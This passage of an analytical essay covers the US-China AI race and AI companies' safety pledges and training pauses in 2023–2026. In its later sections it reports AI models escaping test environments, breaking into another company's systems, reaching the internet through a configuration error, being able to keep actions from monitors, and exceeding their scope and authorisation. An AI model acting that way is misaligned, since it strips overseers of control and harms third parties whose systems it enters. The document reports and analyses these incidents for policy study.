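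Similar statements from Chinese leaders are much harder to find. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy, argues in the essay *The most dangerous fiction* that the idea of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him with approval and note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have better information than the public and something to gain from fear of China. The general staffs before 1914 were in a similar position when they told politicians that attackers had the advantage.

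Mazarr finds that, in most reports on official Chinese thinking, Chinese experts seem to expect a gradual competition rather than a sudden, disastrous defeat. They think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and that freely available Chinese models may win influence abroad. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the think tank IAPS observes that influential people who doubt that today's language models will ever lead to superintelligence are more common in China than in the United States.

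Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let the Americans develop the technology first. It could let them pay for the research, obtain the results by espionage, and then try to apply them better. A Chinese government with that plan would not want to destroy the American laboratories it was relying on.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote for the 2025 collection, however, describe the United States and China as already racing. They point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models have competed well with Western ones. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. IAPS thinks American security is probably too weak to keep China from following developments inside American projects. Chinese scepticism about language models may fade if those projects succeed.

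Public statements are also poor evidence of what a secretive government intends. A country might talk about gradual progress because it has too few advanced chips to move faster, and change its mind when it gets more. And a story can be true even if the people who tell it profit from it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is good evidence that Americans have claimed more than they know about China's aims, but it can't establish what those aims are.

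American conduct doesn't fully match the talk of a race either. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed its survival depended on beating China to AGI would be unlikely to let China buy such chips.

Believing that there is a race could create one. If China's leaders don't want a race but hear every day that the Americans are in one, they may decide that they have to join, and Americans will then take this as proof that they were right. In an assurance game like the one in the RAND model, a country accelerates once it is sure enough that its rival will. Speeches and lobbying could make both governments that sure without changing what either of them wants.

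### What Americans recommended in an exercise

RAND has run exercises to find out how American officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The participants learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company said it had reached AGI and asked the government for help. The participants, guided by a simulated national security adviser, had to recommend what the president should do.

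Participants' recommendations depended on what they thought AGI would bring. Those who expected the first country to build it to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and wanted it so quickly that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that might make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

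The participants disagreed even though they had the same intelligence reports, so the reports alone didn't determine their answers. The scenario also settled the most disputed question for them, because it specified that China was racing, how much it was spending and when it meant to finish. Real officials would have to work this out from incomplete evidence. Even in the exercise, Predd and colleagues report, participants struggled to judge whether the technical claims were true. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether an announcement of AGI meant a lasting advantage. A government that couldn't do this would have to either trust a company with a financial interest in the claim or assume the worst.

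### Protecting projects instead of threatening them

Some critics of MAIM have proposed ways to make an attack less tempting. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first. They would make the American AI industry better able to withstand an attack and develop defences against a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. They don't claim this would win the race, and they don't want to restrict the pace of research. They took the idea from developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

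Mazarr's alternative, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", is similar but adds a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He doesn't expect either country to rely on the other's word, so he also wants better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and much stronger protection for society against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and other harm from AI.

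These proposals apply Schelling's remedy to AI. Protecting data centres has an advantage over protecting nuclear arms, because a well-protected data centre doesn't threaten anybody's cities. In the table of invented numbers, protecting a project raised the level of fear needed to justify sabotage from 20 to 67 per cent. But protection costs money and slows research, and private companies may resist paying for it. An attacker can also look for whatever companies have left unprotected.

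Protecting AI projects from attack can also conflict with reassuring a rival. Mazarr recommends both hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry and being open with China about American intentions. Hiding a project makes it harder to attack, but it also makes a rival more suspicious. And if an AI escaped its owner's control, a network built to survive every attack might be harder to shut down.

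Verification could ease some of that suspicion. Brundage thinks outsiders can track AI projects by the large quantities of specialised chips and electricity they use, though it is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look so alike that inspectors would have to see secrets no government wants to reveal. They suggest that leading countries and companies agree on ways to mark military AI systems so others can recognise them.

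Cooperation on safety may be easier because neither country wants the other to lose control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. For the same reason, Rendall and colleagues want countries to share methods of controlling AI. They think even research by one country alone could make everyone safer if it publishes the results. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Such promises are hard to check, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep one if it felt it was losing ground.

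Mueller recommends talks between the United States and China about shared dangers, which might make both a little more willing to accept the existing situation. He also advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power, since an insecure rival may believe it. But he says the American government has only a little influence on these expectations. The companies and investors who do most to create them have a strong incentive to make AGI sound as powerful as possible, because that brings in money.

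## AI companies: racing and pausing, 2023–2026

The race models mostly describe countries, but private companies are building the systems. For a company, moving first means deploying a system prematurely rather than attacking a rival. Executives often defend a fast pace by arguing that a developer who slows down only hands the lead to a less careful one. That is true only if rivals keep going, the delay is long enough for one of them to get ahead, and that rival is less careful. Several leading companies slowed down in 2026, so we can check some of this argument against what happened.

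### Promises to slow down

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It said that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

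Armstrong and colleagues had similarly recommended that teams merge. But OpenAI kept the right to judge how careful the rival was and how close it was to AGI, and a company that thinks it is the safest will rarely judge a rival careful enough. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 without this promise. The charter on OpenAI's website still contained it in June.

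In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) set out to prevent catastrophes caused directly by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. If Anthropic's own models improved faster than its safeguards, the company would have to pause training more powerful ones. Anthropic adopted this rule without waiting for anyone else, and in *Responsible Capability Scaling* it called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

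In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to judge how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. Under the revision, OpenAI might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

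The 2018 and 2025 provisions are consistent, since OpenAI would help a careful rival and loosen its own rules in response to a careless one. But the 2025 provision helps make the familiar warning about falling standards come true. Because OpenAI decided in advance to respond this way, a rival's careless release could lower OpenAI's standards even if OpenAI was still ahead.

### Anthropic rewrites its pledge

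On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to pause in a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which contains perhaps the clearest statement of the argument against slowing down alone. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". It added that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulators.

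Anthropic admitted that the situation it described "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. So no rival had taken advantage of a pause by Anthropic. The company gave up its promise because of a forecast, much as a government considering preventive war acts on what it expects a rival to do years later.

In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. The federal government had also turned against regulation. And one company might not be able to build some of the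 safeguards for future models on its own. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, according to which meeting the strictest standard was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

Under the old policy, though, a company that couldn't build the necessary safeguards was supposed to stop. Anthropic might have faced a very long pause because the safeguards were hard to build, but only the argument about competitors explains why a long pause would have been wrong.

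Anthropic kept some commitments to delay, which appear in an appendix about competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match its most capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier can make such a case for its own models, Anthropic will match their precautions, delaying if necessary. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the fourth revision since February, still has the appendix.

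These rules are much like those a player in an assurance game would write, but they don't cover a close race in which one rival can't prove that it is careful. Armstrong and colleagues found that a leader with a close rival is under the most pressure to cut corners, and Anthropic now has no duty to delay in such a race. A pledge that requires strong evidence about every competitor may also never take effect, because companies keep much of that evidence secret.

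The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider safety promises by AI companies worthless. A board member defended the change by writing that Anthropic would no longer tie itself to the mast. Unlike Odysseus, though, Anthropic could always free itself, because it could rewrite its policy whenever its board agreed. In Schelling's account, bargainers gain by giving up an option only if they can't get it back, so the 2023 pledge was never going to convince a rival that Anthropic couldn't race, although Anthropic says the pledge did make it build better safeguards.

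### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Anthropic reported unauthorised actions by its own models the same month. Both companies then slowed some of their work. The dates below come from two OpenAI posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and from three news reports, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well.

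| Company | What it held back | For how long | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July incident | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted with new security rules |
| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Disclosed around the end of August |
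| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, from about 20 September | Resumed on 1 October, without internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled in late September | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |

OpenAI's slowdown became public on 7 August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was about to finish. "Critical" is the top rating in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading company had slowed one of its own models over hacking fears before.

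eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* describes the August pause as "narrower than the word implies". Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. But OpenAI had to move its research into better-isolated systems, one project at a time, and wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Anthropic's behaviour is harder to follow. On 14 August it announced that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later OpenAI described its own pause, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies seemed to have swapped roles, since Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public. About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. That pause was probably already under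 way when Anthropic told the public that none was necessary, although it may have meant a broader pause.

OpenAI's second stop was shorter but broader. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and ways to reach the live internet, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that training had restarted on 1 October, so the public learned of the restart three weeks after it happened.

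OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest example here of a company refusing to deploy prematurely. OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI could still sell customers GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, while it worked on a replacement.

In mid-September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta, too, had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. In August, the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* had presented Meta as the company speeding up.

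### What the rivals did meanwhile

Competitors kept releasing models. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August and claimed that it equalled models OpenAI and Anthropic were already selling (9to5Mac). During OpenAI's 11-day pause in September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 (Reuters) and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon (9to5Google). The rivals probably had these models well under way before OpenAI paused, so we can't judge from the releases how much the pause helped them.

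OpenAI didn't obviously lose its place. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing the August pause, and claimed that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that in November the replacement for the cancelled model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 per cent on a test of long professional tasks, at a twentieth of the cost.

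Companies choose which of their own results to advertise, and these comparisons leave out the more important one, between OpenAI's actual models in November and the models it would have had without any pauses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that the pause would delay later models, not the next one (Liu, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). The September launch of Astra therefore tells us little about how much the August pause set OpenAI back. Nobody outside the company can know how good its models would have been without the pauses, but no competitor visibly pulled away.

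Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, was holding back some of its own training in the same summer, so a reckless company did not take over from a careful one. The two don't seem to have coordinated, as each was responding to incidents with its own models. But someone at OpenAI who had insisted in July that Anthropic was certain to continue at full speed would have been wrong. Tan assumes the same kind of certainty in arguing for deploying first.

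It is also hard to say which company was less careful. After a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that OpenAI's agents could have used a flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. Companies that can't confirm each other's precautions can easily assume the worst about them.

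### Why the companies paused

Altman said OpenAI paused because models were improving faster than its ability to control them. He told TIME that the company's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes acted against the goals their developers had set. According to the Tribune article *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, he said that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Six months earlier, Anthropic had argued that acting unilaterally could make the world less safe.

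The repairs support his account. OpenAI's systems had real weaknesses, the company found more when it looked, and it restarted training as it fixed them. It also accepted a lasting increase in its use of computing power, which it estimated at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power its new monitoring covers. A company that only wanted good publicity could have announced a measure that used less.

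But safety and self-interest both favored cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that exceeds its instructions is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, so OpenAI might have cancelled it for commercial reasons alone. The company had already lost its head of safety systems and its head of ethics. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and that more of its researchers would have left if it hadn't paused.

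Liability may have played a part too. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered damage might sue. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public and had strong reason to avoid another break-in just before a listing. They could also have been genuinely concerned about safety, and we can't separate these motives without a public record of the discussions.

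Government pressure looks like a weaker explanation. The president opposed slowing down, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra, which doesn't sound like a company obeying an order. Officials may still have pressed both companies in private, since both were going through a voluntary federal review whose details are secret.

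More troublingly, OpenAI may have paused because it had little to lose. Astra was nearly ready, the company expected it to be the best model available, and Altman knew the pause would delay only later releases. If so, the August pause is evidence about how a company acts when it has a strong product on the way, and a company that had fallen behind might not have paused.

OpenAI was behind Anthropic in revenue, though. Liu reports that OpenAI's investors were disappointed with its second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, when Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion, and that its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion. These finances made any delay more expensive and gave sceptics another theory about OpenAI's motives. Some users quoted by Liu suspected marketing, or a convenient excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and pointed out that outsiders can't tell a safety pause from a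 failed run. The August pause was hardly an excuse for a failure, given how well Astra performed a few weeks later. I am less confident about GPT-6.1 Astra, which the public never saw.

### From weeks to months

A leader loses little by pausing briefly. Suppose a company is eight weeks ahead of its nearest rival. It would lose about one week of that lead in a two-week pause that stops half of the work that matters, and just over a week and a half in an 11-day pause that stops everything. A complete pause of six months would put it 18 weeks behind, unless the rival paused too.

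The continuing safeguards may slow companies more than the pauses did. If OpenAI's 20 per cent overhead applied to all its computing, and progress depended only on computing, the company would do about 83 per cent as much work as before, a loss of nearly nine weeks a year. The true loss is smaller because OpenAI monitors only some of its work, but a rival that skipped the monitoring would gain this time every year. Whether careful companies can keep up such precautions is a better test of the argument about careless rivals than whether they can stop for a fortnight.

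A long pause also gives rivals time to react. OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause only after most of it was over, and Anthropic did much the same, so competitors had little chance to take advantage. If a company announced that it would stop for a year, its rivals could hire its researchers, court its customers and raise money on the expectation of overtaking it. Companies further behind would also have time to catch up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported fears in American companies and in Washington that a slowdown would let China take the lead, at a time when freely available models were closing the gap.

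It is unclear how much the short pauses improved safety. OpenAI spent August strengthening its test environments, and in September a model got onto the internet anyway. Two weeks may be enough to isolate a network, but nobody knows how long it would take to do the research needed to build a model that doesn't try to get out. The pauses of 2026 are good evidence that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without losing its position, but they don't show whether one could stop for as long as that research might take.

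### Looking for a referee

Many people inside the companies want an outside party to make a longer slowdown possible. In late July, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that the signers he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but want the companies to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, if the time comes.

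Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, which is plausible given the money involved. Axios put the share of the American stock market tied to AI at roughly 40 per cent. But the signers of the letter were asking for a way to hold back together, which fits an assurance game better. Their request doesn't prove that they would hold back, since Baliga and Sjöström showed that a player who means to race also has a reason to sound conciliatory.

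In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology writer M. G. Siegler compared the mood of that summer to a yellow flag in motor racing, when all the drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. Racing drivers obey the flag because officials punish those who don't, but the AI companies had no equivalent officials.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, then coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Musk posted "Dario is right".

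Outside evaluators slow a company down very little, which is probably why Anthropic could promise unconditionally to use them. They could still matter a great deal, because Anthropic's remaining duties to delay depend on evidence about its competitors, and Abraham and colleagues consider verification essential to any agreement not to race. If evaluators inside each company could report what they saw, a company would no longer have to guess whether its rival was holding back.

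Zuckerberg disagreed with Amodei, implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He cited Meta's delay of its Muse model as an example of a company acting responsibly on its own. If he is right that companies can delay dangerous models alone, then competition doesn't force them to release those models.

Critics doubted that the companies wanted rules. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require. Mandatory audits would have bound OpenAI's rivals too, so a company afraid of careless competitors should want them, even if it might sincerely prefer one national rule to many state ones.

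On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for them. Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It may help the companies learn about each other's precautions, but it neither requires any of them to slow down nor protects a company that slows down from rivals that don't.

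Trump did not want to go further. The same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and three days earlier he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His government had just agreed to a dialogue with China about AI, but the companies could not expect Washington to make them all slow down together.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, when Anthropic was days away from its stock-market debut. OpenAI rated the new model "critical" for hacking, as it had its predecessor. According to InfoCity, it was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and filters before putting the model on sale.
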